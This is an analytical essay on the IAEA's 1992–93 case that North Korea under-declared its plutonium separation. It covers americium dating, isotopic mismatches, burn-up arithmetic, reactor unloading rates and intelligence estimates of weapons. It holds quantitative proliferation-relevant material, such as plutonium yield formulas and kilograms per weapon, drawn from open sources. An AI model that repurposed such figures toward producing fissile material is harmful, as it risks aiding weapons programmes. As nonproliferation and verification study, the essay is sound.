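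A solvent would have to change the ratio of americium to plutonium substantially to shift a date by even one year. To make two-year-old plutonium look one year old, it would have to wash out about half the americium and none of the plutonium. To make the same plutonium look three years old, it would have to remove about 35 per cent of the plutonium and none of the americium. A solvent that lifted whole grains off the surface would remove both elements together and leave the ratio unchanged. A single campaign in 1990 could have produced all three dates only if solvents had preferentially removed americium in some places and plutonium in others.

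The IAEA's answer relied on more than chemistry. Albright reports that the agency also analysed samples from nearby areas where the operators had never used solvents, and found the same type of inconsistencies.

This answer is good but incomplete. Some of the dust outside the glove boxes must have escaped from inside them. It is a proper check if it escaped before the cleaning, when it still had its original ratio, but dust that escaped afterwards could have carried the altered ratio. Albright does not say how the IAEA knew that nobody had used solvents outside the glove boxes. The claim of "the same type of inconsistencies" is also weaker than a claim of the same three dates. Albright describes the results as "not incontrovertible", although he adds that the agency was confident there had been more campaigns than North Korea had declared.

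According to Albright, some IAEA and US government officials who had studied the case thought that North Korea's account of how it had run the reactor could explain a few of the inconsistencies. They did not think it could explain others, particularly those in the glove-box measurements.

The apparent date of 1991 is the strongest part of this evidence. Leftover americium and old plutonium from 1975 could both make a sample from 1990 look older, so an apparent date of 1989 has several possible innocent explanations. For 1991, the main alternatives are a solvent that removed americium selectively and a second purification of the same plutonium. The IAEA's samples from uncleaned areas count against the solvent explanation. A second purification would leave the plutonium's isotopic composition almost unchanged, so the residue should still match the product North Korea handed over.

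## Matching the plutonium to the waste and to the fuel

Albright reports that the residue in the glove boxes and several samples of waste had a different share of plutonium-240 from the declared plutonium that North Korea handed over. He does not say whether the dust from 1991 was among the residue that differed, so a second purification of the 1990 plutonium remains possible. But the mismatch was a separate problem for North Korea, because it did not depend on americium. Cleaning the glove boxes could not have caused it, since a solvent removes plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 equally.

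### Plutonium that did not match its waste

Plutonium and waste from one campaign should match if the fuel was uniform, or if the plant lost the same fraction of plutonium from every batch.

Paragraph 7 of INFCIRC/419, the IAEA's 1993 report to its members, lists two inconsistencies. The first, (a), is that the declared plutonium was "not consistent with the irradiation history of the fuel" that North Korea said it came from. The second, (b), is that the plutonium, the waste and the declared irradiation history were "mutually inconsistent and inconsistent with the declaration that they resulted from the single campaign". Inspectors could establish the first from the plutonium and North Korea's account of the reactor, without waste samples. A later IAEA fact sheet describes the mismatch between the plutonium and the waste as the centre of the dispute.

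Albright writes that the IAEA's samples contained slightly more than 97.5 per cent plutonium-239, which he equates to about 2.25 to 2.5 per cent plutonium-240. He does not give separate figures for the plutonium and the waste, or say which had more plutonium-240. If the range covers all the samples, the plutonium-240 content of the two differed by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

A laboratory could easily have measured a difference of this size. A share of 2.5 per cent is about 11 per cent larger than one of 2.25 per cent, while a count of 2,000 plutonium-240 atoms has a relative error of only about 2 per cent. Measurement error is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the dispute was about what caused the difference.

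In his 2000 talk in Washington, Albright said that the plutonium in one waste tank would not match the plutonium in another.

### Gloves of different colours

Inspectors compared their finding to a mismatched pair of gloves. In Albright's talk, one glove was red and the other yellow, and the IAEA had to find the missing partner of each. In the version Lewis repeats, which an IAEA official told Albright, the gloves were red and green. In the PNNL transcript, Demetrius Perricos credits the image to Blix, who used it when he briefed the UN Security Council.

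One glove stands for the declared plutonium and the other for the waste that inspectors sampled. According to the IAEA text of his briefing, Blix concluded from the waste that North Korea had some plutonium it had not declared, and from the declared plutonium that there was some waste the inspectors had not seen. The IAEA was therefore looking for two missing gloves.

The comparison is slightly oversimplified because it assumes that neither sample was a mixture. If one tank held waste from both the declared campaign and a hidden one, its composition would not match the declared plutonium. The declared campaign's waste would still be in the tank, and only the hidden plutonium would be missing. If the operators had instead blended plutonium from two campaigns and shown inspectors waste from only one, some waste would be missing, but perhaps no plutonium.

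Mixing can therefore explain why one of the two samples has no matching counterpart, but not how a single uniform lot of fuel could produce both. Plutonium of at least two compositions had passed through the plant or its waste tanks, whatever the operators mixed.

The IAEA may have had other grounds for expecting hidden waste. Albright said in the same talk that the waste in the laboratory was consistent with the declaration. He probably meant the quantity of waste, because he went on to say that North Korea would have had to put the waste from any extra fuel somewhere else. Otherwise, his statement contradicts the isotopic results.

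### What a mixture hides

The plutonium-240 share of a mixture is an average, weighted by the amount of plutonium from each source:

share in the mixture = (amount A × share A + amount B × share B) / (amount A + amount B)

The result always falls between the two original shares. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Source A | Source B | Plutonium-240 in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 6 g at 2.0% | 4 g at 3.0% | 2.4% |
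| 6 kg at 2.0% | 4 kg at 3.0% | 2.4% |
| 9 g at 2.2% | 1 g at 4.2% | 2.4% |
| 8 g at 1.5% | 2 g at 6.0% | 2.4% |
| 10 g at 2.4% | none | 2.4% |

An analyst who finds 2.4 per cent cannot tell which row is true. If she already knows the composition of both sources, she can work out their proportions:

fraction from B = (share in the mixture − share A) / (share B − share A)

With sources at 2.0 and 3.0 per cent, the fraction from B is 0.4 / 1.0, or 40 per cent. This rules out three of the rows but does not distinguish 10 grams from 10 kilograms. The IAEA knew the composition of the declared plutonium, but if there was a second source, nobody had shown inspectors an unmixed sample of it.

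Measuring all the plutonium in a tank would help only in part. Suppose 4 grams of it came from source B. If the plant lost 31 per cent of its plutonium to waste and equipment, as North Korea declared according to Albright's figures, those 4 grams would correspond to about 9 grams of separated plutonium. If it lost 1 per cent, they would correspond to nearly 400 grams. The tank might also hold only part of the waste.

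The composition also did not show which reactor the extra plutonium came from because, according to Albright, the IAEA could not tell plutonium made in the 5 MWe reactor from plutonium made in the Soviet-supplied IRT reactor. In January 1993, senior agency officials told North Korea that they could not rule out undeclared reprocessing of fuel from either reactor.

### Working back to the burn-up

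The plutonium's composition also had to fit the fuel's declared history. Albright's figures for gas-graphite reactors imply that the plutonium-240 share rises by about 0.75 percentage points for every 100 MWd/t at low burn-up.

Albright used this relation to interpret the IAEA's samples. He inferred an average burn-up of roughly 300 to 330 MWd/t from a plutonium-240 share of 2.25 to 2.5 per cent. Fuel with that burn-up contains about 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium per tonne.

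A similar calculation works for the fuel that North Korea declared. The 86 damaged rods in Lewis's account would have weighed about 533 kilograms. Albright's figure of 130 grams of plutonium in those rods gives about 0.24 kilograms per tonne of fuel, and Lewis's figure of 90 grams gives about 0.17. These concentrations are calculated from two sources' figures and are not an IAEA finding. The table converts both concentrations to burn-up using Albright's factor of 0.9 grams per megawatt-day.

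| | If the rods held 130 g | If the rods held 90 g | Albright's reading of the IAEA samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium per tonne of fuel | 244 g | 169 g | 270–300 g |
| Average burn-up | 271 MWd/t | 188 MWd/t | 300–330 MWd/t |
| Plutonium-240 share | about 2.0% | about 1.4% | 2.25–2.5% |

If the rods held 130 grams, the samples imply 11 to 23 per cent more plutonium per tonne than North Korea declared. Albright's conversion factor can be off by 10 per cent, so the 11 per cent gap may not be a real discrepancy. If the rods held 90 grams, the samples imply at least 60 per cent more, which is far more than error in the factor could explain.

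Estimates of the reactor's early performance come close to the lower figure. A US official told Albright that if North Korea had unloaded half the core in 1989, the average burn-up of all the fuel would have been only 200 MWd/t. Jung, Bosse and Göttsche (2025), in *Reconstructing North Korea’s Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis*, assume 185 MWd/t for a core that ran from 1986 to 1989. They took this value from an earlier study, which based it on the reactor's operating periods and assumed output. At 185 MWd/t, 86 average rods would contain 89 grams of plutonium, almost exactly Lewis's figure.

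The match may be a coincidence, or North Korea may have calculated the contents of the damaged rods from the average for the whole core. In that case, the IAEA would have found plutonium with a much higher burn-up than declared, and North Korean officials would naturally have answered that the damaged rods were not average. Albright reports that the IAEA did calculate a higher burn-up than North Korea claimed, and that North Korea replied that the agency had not properly allowed for variation in the fuel.

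A higher burn-up in the declared rods could not by itself account for much plutonium. At 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms per tonne, the 86 rods would contain 144 to 160 grams of plutonium. That is 14 to 30 grams more than Albright's figure and 54 to 70 grams more than Lewis's, so kilograms of plutonium would require many more rods.

### Old waste from 1975

North Korea said the waste did not match the plutonium because waste from its 1975 separation had mixed with the newer waste. The older plutonium came from a different reactor, so it could well have had a different composition, and operators might have moved old waste into a newer tank.

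It would have taken a fair amount of old plutonium to change the plutonium-240 share throughout the newer waste. If the 40 grams of plutonium that Albright says North Korea lost to waste and equipment contained 2.25 per cent plutonium-240, raising the share to 2.5 per cent would have taken two grams of old plutonium containing 7.5 per cent plutonium-240, or four grams containing 5 per cent. Lowering the share from 2.5 to 2.25 per cent would have taken at least 4.4 grams, even if the old plutonium contained no plutonium-240.

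North Korea said it had separated only a few grams in the 1970s. For the old waste to contain several grams more, its scientists would have had to lose about as much plutonium as they recovered, which is possible in a first experiment. Old waste could much more easily explain an odd result from one tank than the same result from all of them. If that tank held only 4 grams of the newer plutonium, a tenth as much old plutonium would have had the same effect.

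Measuring isotopes in the waste could test this explanation. By 1992, the cerium-144 in waste from 1975 would have decayed almost completely, while about two-thirds of the caesium-137 would have remained. A tank with a substantial amount of old waste would therefore contain too little cerium-144 for the amount of caesium-137. It would also contain less plutonium-241 than expected, because more than half of the plutonium-241 from 1975 would have decayed. Albright does not report whether the IAEA made either comparison.

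Old waste cannot explain inconsistency (a), which concerns the declared plutonium and the fuel it came from, so North Korea needed another explanation.

### Uneven irradiation

Burn-up normally varies several-fold across such a core, but North Korea told the IAEA that burn-up in its reactor had been even more uneven in the first years. According to an IAEA official, the control rods, which absorb neutrons, were positioned asymmetrically, leaving fewer neutrons on one side of the core. Albright adds that chemical impurities in the fuel might also have caused significant asymmetries.

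Damaged rods from a heavily irradiated part of the core would contain more plutonium-240 than the average rod. A burn-up of 300 to 330 MWd/t is 1.5 to 1.8 times the averages of 185 and 200 MWd/t, well within the normal variation. The samples could therefore be accurate even if the reactor's average output was as low as North Korea implied.

Uneven irradiation can also mislead an analyst who measures a blend. Heavily irradiated rods contribute more plutonium to it, and a larger share of their plutonium is plutonium-240. For example, suppose half the rods have a burn-up of 180 MWd/t and the other half 360 MWd/t, both invented figures. Their average burn-up is 270 MWd/t. With Albright's factors, the two halves contain 162 and 324 grams of plutonium per tonne, with plutonium-240 shares of 1.35 and 2.7 per cent. The blend is:

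(162 × 1.35% + 324 × 2.7%) / (162 + 324) = 2.25%

This corresponds to a burn-up of 300 MWd/t, above the true average of 270. A twofold difference in burn-up among the damaged rods would therefore be enough to reconcile 130 grams of plutonium in 86 rods with the lower end of the sampled range. Reconciling 90 grams with the samples would take a much larger spread, with half the rods at around 40 MWd/t and half at around 330. North Korea's complaint has some merit on this point, although it is strongest if Albright's figures for the declaration are correct.

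Even the mismatch between the plutonium and the waste could, in principle, have come from a single campaign. Suppose the operators dissolved the rods in two batches, each containing 65 grams of plutonium. The first had 2.0 per cent plutonium-240 and the second 2.6 per cent. The plant was new, so it lost half of the plutonium in the first batch, mostly as plutonium filled and coated clean equipment, but only 7.5 grams from the second. These invented figures reproduce the totals that Albright gives, with 90 grams in the product and 40 grams lost:

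waste and equipment: (32.5 × 2.0% + 7.5 × 2.6%) / 40 ≈ 2.1%

product: (32.5 × 2.0% + 57.5 × 2.6%) / 90 ≈ 2.4%

The difference is about as large as any that fits Albright's range. Albright says North Korea blamed the old waste, so it does not seem to have made this argument. But the argument shows that a small isotopic mismatch is weaker evidence of a second campaign than the image of the gloves suggests. An inspector would need to know how burn-up varied among the rods and in what order the plant processed them.

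### Why the glove boxes were harder to explain

Some US and IAEA officials thought North Korea's account of the reactor could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but they did not think it could explain the glove-box results. Albright does not say which inconsistencies it could explain. The most likely is the burn-up of the declared plutonium, since that depended directly on where the rods had been and how the reactor had run.

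Old waste was a poor explanation for the dust in the glove boxes. Waste leaves the process before the final purification, so it does not normally reach the glove boxes. Somebody would have had to bring the 1975 waste into them or put it back through the plant for it to affect the dust. The 1975 experiment could have contaminated the glove boxes if scientists had later moved equipment or finished plutonium from it into them, but Albright attributes a different claim to North Korea.

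Uneven irradiation could explain some variation in the plutonium-240 content of the dust. With the two hypothetical batches, dust from the first would contain 2.0 per cent plutonium-240 and dust from the second 2.6 per cent, and neither would match the blended product. But both batches would have gone through the plant in the same spring, and because purification reset the americium dating, nothing that happened in the reactor could make one look a year older or younger than the other.

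The dates and isotopes together were therefore much harder for North Korea to explain than either alone. The evidence would be strongest if the same swipe had both an unexpected date and an unexpected plutonium-240 share, but Albright does not say whether any did.

North Korea's two explanations, even taken together, did not account for all the results. This matters more than the number of anomalies, although Lewis quotes Albright as writing that for many people, "the sheer number of anomalies was perhaps the strongest evidence" of undeclared separation. The number is weaker evidence than it seems because the anomalies were not independent. A single hidden campaign could have caused the anomalies in the dates, the waste and the glove boxes, but a misunderstanding about the damaged rods could also have caused more than one.

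### The missing records

North Korea's explanations were specific enough to check. The IAEA asked for operating records of the facilities, and later for historical records and records of waste and waste disposal sites. These are the kinds of record that would have been most useful:

| Record | What it would have tested | What inspectors could have compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Daily heat output of the reactor | The average burn-up when the damaged rods came out | Burn-up of rods still in the core |
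| Control-rod positions | Whether one side of the core received fewer neutrons | Rods from opposite sides of the core |
| Impurity tests on the fuel | Whether impurities made the irradiation uneven | Unused rods from the same production lots |
| Position and removal date of each damaged rod | The burn-up those rods should have had | Plutonium-240 in the declared product |
| Order in which the plant dissolved the rods, with losses from each batch | Whether one campaign could have produced mismatched plutonium and waste | Plutonium left in the equipment |
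| Transfers into and between waste tanks | Whether waste from 1975 entered the newer tanks | Cerium and caesium in each tank |
| Glove-box batch records | When workers purified and blended plutonium | Dates and isotopes from the swipes |

Albright says North Korea provided few operating records, and none to support its claims about the control rods and impurities. The sixth inspection team received some more information in January 1993, but the IAEA judged the documents inadequate. In February a North Korean delegation brought to Vienna what Blix called relevant data on the operation of the 5 MWe reactor. He told the Security Council that these data did nothing to clear up the serious inconsistencies, although the two sides had by then resolved some relatively minor ones.

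Some of the missing records may never have existed, since a badly run plant might not have noted which rods went into which batch, especially on its first run. But any operator needs to know how much heat a reactor is producing and where its control rods are, so North Korea should have been able to provide logs of both.

North Korea handed over thousands of pages of records in 2008. Lewis quotes a news report by Warren Strobel in which US officials and a private analyst said an initial review had found no evidence of covert plutonium extraction before 1992. Albright told Strobel that the reactor records were consistent with North Korea's account and that forging them would be "tremendously difficult".

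The records support North Korea's account of the reactor's history, but they had to agree with the samples as well as with one another. Albright's quoted remarks concern the reactor records and do not explain why the glove boxes contained plutonium that looked as if workers had purified it in 1989 and 1991. A complete explanation would have needed equally detailed records from the Radiochemical Laboratory.

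### Untangling mixed waste by computer

Later methods might let inspectors learn more from mixed waste than the IAEA could in 1992. Jung, Bosse and Göttsche tested one of them in a computer simulation of the 5 MWe reactor. They assumed that a single tank held waste from five or six full cores, and asked whether an inspector could work out each core's burn-up from one sample.

Their method depends on elements that remain in the waste, such as barium, europium and samarium. They selected eight isotopic ratios that respond to burn-up at the low levels typical of this reactor. For each ratio, the model adds up the isotopes from every core:

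ratio in the tank = total of isotope j from all cores / total of isotope k from all cores

Many combinations of cores could fit one ratio, but the eight ratios change differently with burn-up, so fewer combinations fit them all. The program uses a form of Bayesian inference. It starts with a range of possible burn-ups for each core, which could come from a declaration. It then calculates how well each combination would reproduce the measured ratios, allowing for a 5 per cent error, and gives more weight to the combinations that fit.

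When Jung and colleagues allowed a wide range of values, the results clustered around the true burn-up of all five cores. They then gave the program false ranges, all higher than the true values, and the results clustered at the bottom of each range. An inspector who saw this pattern would know that the declared burn-up was too high. The method could not determine how long ago each core had left the reactor.

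They also compared a history in which North Korea unloaded the whole core in 1989 with one in which the fuel stayed in until 1994. The program favoured the correct history in both tests, but the estimate of total plutonium improved only slightly. The starting estimate for the reactor's whole history up to 2018 was 81 ± 3 kilograms. The simulated measurements changed it to 79 ± 2 kilograms when the core had stayed in until 1994, and to 83 ± 3 kilograms when it had been unloaded in 1989.

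The tests favoured the method because the same kind of model both generated and interpreted the simulated samples. Jung and colleagues have not yet tried it on real waste from a reactor with a known history. They also assumed that each batch of waste came from a full core, which fixed the amount of fuel each batch represented. In 1992 this amount was one of the main things the IAEA did not know, since North Korea might have removed 86 rods, half the core or all of it. The simulation did not include partial unloading, although Jung and colleagues say the method could be adapted to include it.

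## How much plutonium was unaccounted for

The samples contradicted North Korea's account but could not show how much plutonium it had left out, because they did not reveal how much fuel had gone through the plant. The missing amount depends on this simple product:

separated plutonium = weight of fuel reprocessed × plutonium per tonne × share recovered

The isotopes suggested that each tonne of fuel contained 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium. The share of plutonium recovered cannot exceed 100 per cent, and even the poor result that North Korea declared was about 69 per cent. To estimate the weight of fuel, the IAEA had only North Korea's statement that it had reprocessed some damaged rods.

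A 6.2-kilogram rod contains about 1.8 grams of plutonium at 0.285 kilograms per tonne, the midpoint of Albright's range. The 86 damaged rods in Lewis's account would contain about 150 grams, and the 7,700 rods of a full core nearly 14 kilograms. Plutonium from the damaged rods and from the full core would look alike in the laboratory if the average burn-up was the same.

### Grams or kilograms

Albright reports that IAEA inspectors developed two scenarios to explain the inconsistencies. In the IRT scenario, North Korea had reprocessed more fuel from its Soviet-supplied research reactor than it had admitted, which would add at most a few tens of grams of plutonium. In the 5 MWe scenario, it had taken extra rods from the larger reactor and reprocessed them in the Radiochemical Laboratory, which could add several kilograms. Either scenario would make the Initial Report false, but only the second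 could have given North Korea enough plutonium for a bomb.

The two scenarios would have left very different amounts of waste. At Blix's figure of 200 cubic metres of waste per kilogram of plutonium, 30 grams of extra plutonium would leave about 6 cubic metres, and 10 kilograms would leave 2,000. Waste does not shrink quite in proportion, since even a small run leaves rinsing liquid, but the gap is so wide that inspecting the suspected waste sites might have shown which scenario was correct.

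Albright does not explain how the IAEA arrived at "a few tens" of grams. Dreicer's study of the IRT reactor gives a much higher ceiling, using this formula:

plutonium (grams per year) = power (MW) × load factor × 365 × 0.30 to 0.40

The load factor is the reactor's actual output over a year as a share of what it would produce at constant full power. Dreicer used 0.22, from the figures declared to the IAEA. He assumed the reactor ran at 2 megawatts for nine years from August 1965, then at 4 megawatts for the three years before safeguards began in August 1977. This gives 0.5 kilograms of plutonium for the first nine years and 0.3 for the next three, or 0.8 kilograms in all. Designers of such reactors leave a wide safety margin, so operators can run them at up to 50 per cent above the declared power with little or no modification. At 50 per cent above the declared power, the total would be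 1.2 kilograms.

These figures are upper limits on the plutonium in irradiated material, and Dreicer does not claim that anyone separated it. He also assumed that the operators had plenty of uranium targets to put in the reactor to make plutonium, whereas the IAEA's scenario concerned the reactor's fuel. This difference may explain much of the gap between tens of grams and 800 grams.

The estimate also depends on when the reactor started. Dreicer says 1965, but Albright says 1975. If Albright is right, the reactor ran for only about two years before safeguards began, and Dreicer's method would give about 0.2 kilograms of plutonium.

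Safeguards did not completely block this route after 1977. Dreicer notes that the IAEA's criteria did not require a special analysis of research reactors of 25 megawatts or less. By his method, the IRT reactor could have made roughly 3 kilograms of plutonium by mid-1992 if inspectors had missed everything. Even that amount is less than half of Albright's estimate for half a core of the 5 MWe reactor.

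### The 1989 shutdown

To separate kilograms of plutonium, North Korea would have had to remove much of the 5 MWe reactor's fuel, and operators normally shut the reactor down to do that. On 7 December 1993, US Secretary of Defense Les Aspin said on television that North Korea had shut it down for 100 days in 1989. He thought this might have given the country enough plutonium for one bomb, or one and a half "at the outside". In June 1994, a US official told Albright that 100 days was only an order-of-magnitude figure and that the shutdown had lasted closer to 70 days.

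The difference matters because unloading a reactor rod by rod is slow. Albright estimated the speed from Calder Hall, the British power station with reactors of a similar design. Each Calder Hall reactor held about 10,200 rods and had two machines for removing them, and refuelling took six weeks. One machine could therefore remove about 120 rods a day. At the same rate, the calculation for North Korea's smaller rods is:

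- 120 rods a day × 6.2 kilograms ≈ 0.75 tonnes a day
- 48 tonnes ÷ 0.75 tonnes a day ≈ 65 days to empty the core
- a further 32 to 65 days to put in new fuel with the same machine, if loading takes between half as long as unloading and just as long

Replacing all the fuel would take 100 to 130 days, so North Korea could have replaced half to two-thirds of the core in 70 days. In the 100 days Aspin cited, it could have replaced at least three-quarters, and perhaps all of it.

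A second machine would have halved these times and allowed a complete change in 50 to 65 days. North Korea used two machines when it emptied the reactor in 1994, and the work took about five weeks, according to dates an IAEA official gave Albright. This is close to the 32 days that the Calder Hall rate implies. But another official said a new, faster machine had arrived only a few weeks before the work began. If that was the second machine, North Korea probably had only one in 1989, and it more likely removed half to two-thirds of the core than all of it. Albright, who had no details of the machine used in 1989, allowed for anything from half the core to all of it, or roughly 25 to 50 tonnes.

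The shutdown gave North Korea time to remove the fuel, but there could have been an innocent reason for it. *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework* (Braun, Hecker and colleagues, 2016), which draws on visits to Yongbyon that began in 2004, describes trouble in the reactor's early years. Neutrons were unevenly distributed, which overheated the lower part of the core, and fuel rods often failed. The operators tried to even out the neutrons by partly inserting the control rods, and later replaced some fuel rods with steel dummies. Such repairs could have kept a new reactor out of service for weeks.

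According to information from the same visits, operators could replace damaged rods between 1986 and 1994 while the reactor was running. If so, they did not need to shut it down for 70 days just to remove 86 rods, which makes the shutdown look more suspicious. They might also have removed some fuel outside the shutdown, although removing half the core would have meant taking out about 4,000 rods.

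### From the fuel to the product

Albright multiplied the amount of fuel by the plutonium in each tonne, then subtracted the losses in the plant.

| | Half the core | Whole core |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel removed in 1989 | 25 t | 50 t |
| Plutonium per tonne | 0.285 kg | 0.285 kg |
| Plutonium in the fuel | 7 kg | 14 kg |
| Plutonium separated, at 90% recovery | 6 kg | 13 kg |

The core held about 48 tonnes, which Albright rounded up. He assumed a loss of 10 per cent because he thought North Korea's declared loss of 30 per cent was high but possible for a plant just starting up, and he expected the operators to improve.

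The plant was probably large enough to reprocess a full core. Albright estimated that its one working line could process 110 to 160 tonnes of fuel a year, depending on the burn-up, so a full core would take three and a half to five months. He assumed the line was sized for fuel from both reactors at Yongbyon, and the half-equipped plant that Blix saw may have been much slower. But the dates from the swipe samples allow for reprocessing spread over 1989 to 1991, so even a slow plant could have finished.

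The next table starts from the half-core estimate and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Plutonium separated | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 kg | – |
| The whole core removed | 12.8 kg | +100% |
| 0.27 or 0.30 kg of plutonium per tonne | 6.1 or 6.8 kg | about ±5% |
| 70% recovered | 5.0 kg | −22% |
| Average burn-up of 200 MWd/t in the removed fuel | 4.1 kg | −37% |
| Only the 86 damaged rods removed | 0.14 kg | −98% |

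The plutonium estimate depends far more on the amount of fuel removed than on anything else. Half the core weighs nearly 50 times as much as 86 rods, while the uncertainty in the isotopic estimate shifts the result by only a few hundred grams. Better analysis of the same samples would therefore have barely narrowed the range. The IAEA needed evidence of how many rods had left the reactor, or of how much waste the plant had produced.

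### What the reactor could have made

The reactor's heat output sets an independent limit on how much plutonium its fuel could contain. Albright uses this formula:

plutonium (kg per year) = heat output (MW) × capacity factor × 365 × 0.0009

The capacity factor means the same as Dreicer's load factor. At 25 megawatts and a capacity factor of 80 per cent, which Albright considers close to the limit for this reactor, the formula gives 6.6 kilograms a year. Braun and colleagues put the best possible output at about 6 kilograms.

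Albright's figures imply that the reactor had been in service for a little over three years by the time of the shutdown. Over 3.1 years, a 25-megawatt reactor would have produced these amounts:

| Average capacity factor, 1986–89 | Plutonium in the core |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5 kg |
| 35% | 9 kg |
| 55% | 14 kg |
| 80% | 20 kg |

The 14 kilograms in Albright's whole-core case is therefore possible, but it requires a capacity factor of 55 per cent. A US official told him that the reactor ran poorly for its first year and a half, then gradually approached its normal power. If it averaged 20 per cent during that first year and a half, it would have had to average 88 per cent for the rest of the period to reach 14 kilograms, which is above what Albright considers its likely limit. If it averaged 30 per cent, it would still have needed 78 per cent afterwards.

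An average of 35 to 40 per cent fits this history better. It corresponds to a burn-up of about 200 MWd/t across the core, which Albright calls consistent with what was known about the reactor's early years. The whole core would then have contained only 9 or 10 kilograms of plutonium.

This lower total can still fit the IAEA's samples. Operators who unload only part of a core usually take the most heavily irradiated fuel first because it contains the most plutonium. If the removed half had an average burn-up of 315 MWd/t and the other half 85, the average for the core would be 200. The removed half would contain about 7 kilograms of plutonium and the remaining half only 2, so emptying the core would have added little.

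Albright's lower figure of 6 kilograms therefore fits the reactor's reported history much better than his upper figure of 13. The upper figure is possible only if North Korea unloaded the entire core and the reactor ran better than his sources described. Nobody outside North Korea could rule that out, because US intelligence agencies did not know the reactor's exact power in those years.

The amount of plutonium still in the reactor could not settle the question either. Albright estimated that the core discharged in 1994 contained about 25 kilograms. The reactor could have produced this with a capacity factor of about 40 per cent if the fuel had been there since 1986, or about 60 per cent if it was loaded after the 1989 shutdown, and both figures are plausible.

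### "One, possibly two" weapons

US intelligence agencies had to judge both how much plutonium North Korea had and whether it had built a bomb. Their collective National Intelligence Estimate of November 1993 reportedly found a "better than even chance" that North Korea had already produced one or two nuclear weapons, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Froscher, 2019), a history by a former CIA analyst of weapons proliferation.

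Press reports differed on how much plutonium this judgement was based on. Deseret News' *Dilemma Deepens over N. Korea's Nuclear Status* (1993) says the estimate allowed for as much as 12 kilograms, enough for two bombs under optimum conditions. Lewis says "one, possibly two" weapons reportedly corresponded to 8 or 9 kilograms.

Neither source gives the calculation. But if the core contained 9 or 10 kilograms and the plant recovered 90 per cent, the product would be 8 to 9 kilograms, which matches the amount Lewis reports. The higher figure, 12 kilograms, is close to Albright's result for a whole core at the higher burn-up. The agencies may have used the lower figure as their best estimate and the higher one as a ceiling.

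The number of bombs also depends on how much plutonium each one requires. In 1994, Albright wrote that a weapon could require up to 10 kilograms of separated plutonium, about twice the amount in the finished device, because some is lost at each step of manufacture. Most of the lost plutonium can be recovered. Albright and Higgins (2000), in *Setting the Record Straight about Plutonium Production in North Korea*, assumed 5 kilograms per weapon. A stock of 8.5 kilograms is too small for one bomb if each requires 10 kilograms, but nearly enough for two if each requires 5.

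The estimates are easy to confuse because some give the plutonium in irradiated fuel and others give the plutonium separated from it.

| Estimate | Plutonium in fuel or other irradiated material | Plutonium separated |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea's declaration, according to Albright | 0.13 kg | 0.09 kg |
| North Korea's declaration, according to Lewis | 0.09 kg | 0.062 kg |
| IAEA's IRT scenario | not given | at most a few tens of grams more than declared |
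| IAEA's 5 MWe scenario | not given | possibly several kilograms more than declared |
| Albright, half to all of the core | 7–14 kg | 6–13 kg |
| US intelligence, according to Lewis | not given | 8–9 kg |
| US intelligence, according to Deseret News | not given | up to 12 kg |
| Dreicer, IRT reactor before safeguards | up to 0.8 kg | no estimate |

Albright's range and the intelligence figures do not independently confirm each other, because he relied on US officials for the length of the shutdown and the reactor's early performance, and the agencies knew about the IAEA's findings. If North Korea had used the shutdown only for repairs, both estimates would be far too high.

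### The State Department's dissent

According to Deseret News, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the Energy Department supported the 1993 judgement, but the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research rejected it, arguing that the data were not persuasive. The agencies had no satellite picture, intercepted message or agent's report that confirmed a weapon. Some senior Clinton administration officials called the estimate a worst case, based on how much plutonium North Korea could have made.

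The bureau could have accepted all the IAEA's findings and still dissented. To have a bomb, North Korea had to have removed enough fuel, separated the plutonium and built a working device. If each step was 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, all three together were only 51 per cent likely. The IAEA's samples showed that somebody had separated some undeclared plutonium, but they were weak evidence that there was enough for a bomb and no evidence that North Korea had built one.

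Froscher quotes three officials who worked on North Korea policy and later described the estimate as "precision without accuracy". He suggests analysts who had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War did not want to repeat the mistake. He also thinks some agencies had developed fixed positions on North Korea. Clinton's national security adviser recalled that the president often received opposite estimates on the same day from the CIA and the State Department's bureau.

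Such a position could mislead. In 1998, for example, the Defense Intelligence Agency mistakenly identified an underground complex at Kumchang-ri as a copy of the plutonium facilities at Yongbyon. American inspectors visited in May 1999 and found neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant.

In public, the agencies were more careful to distinguish plutonium from weapons. According to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, their unclassified assessments from the later 1990s to mid-2001 said only that North Korea had produced enough plutonium for "at least one, and possibly two" weapons. Many readers took this to mean it had the weapons, and the agencies changed their wording in December 2001. A CIA report to Congress in January 2003, quoted by the Arms Control Association, again referred only to plutonium, saying North Korea "probably" had enough. 38 North's *How A.Q. Khan Helped Distort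 America's DPRK Policy* (2010) says the evidence for the agencies' estimate was always circumstantial.

### The records of 2008

For years, estimates of North Korea's plutonium stock had a wider range because the country may have obtained plutonium from reactor fuel unloaded before 1990. In *North Korea's Plutonium Declaration*, Albright, Brannan and Shire (2008) repeated their institute's February 2007 estimate that the country could have 28 to 50 kilograms of separated plutonium. The estimate covered the fuel unloaded in 1994 and 2005 and the possible earlier unloading, less 5 kilograms for the 2006 nuclear test.

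We can estimate the effect of the early unloading by adding up the plutonium from the later fuel. Lewis gives Albright's estimates as 20 to 28 kilograms from the 1994 fuel and 14 to 17 kilograms from the 2005 fuel. Subtracting the plutonium used in the test leaves a total of 29 to 40 kilograms. The top of the published range is 10 kilograms higher, and most of that difference probably came from the disputed years.

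In December 2007, a Japanese newspaper reported that North Korea had declared about 30 kilograms of plutonium. This is near the bottom of the range, where the true figure would probably lie if North Korea had not unloaded a large amount of reactor fuel early on. Albright and colleagues warned that such a low number would increase suspicion that North Korea was withholding some.

On 8 May 2008, US officials received the operating records, which totaled 18,822 pages, according to the Arms Control Association's *NK Delivers Plutonium Documentation*. Sung Kim, the American envoy who brought them back, told reporters that the set appeared complete but that experts would need at least several weeks to translate and review it (The Washington Times, 2008).

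Lewis discussed the first reactions in a blog post later that month. By then, North Korea had declared that it had produced 37 kilograms of plutonium, and it still denied separating any significant amount before 2003. Albright thought the reactor records were consistent with this account, which was striking because he had published the range of 6 to 13 kilograms. But he was speaking within weeks of the handover, before a full review could have finished.

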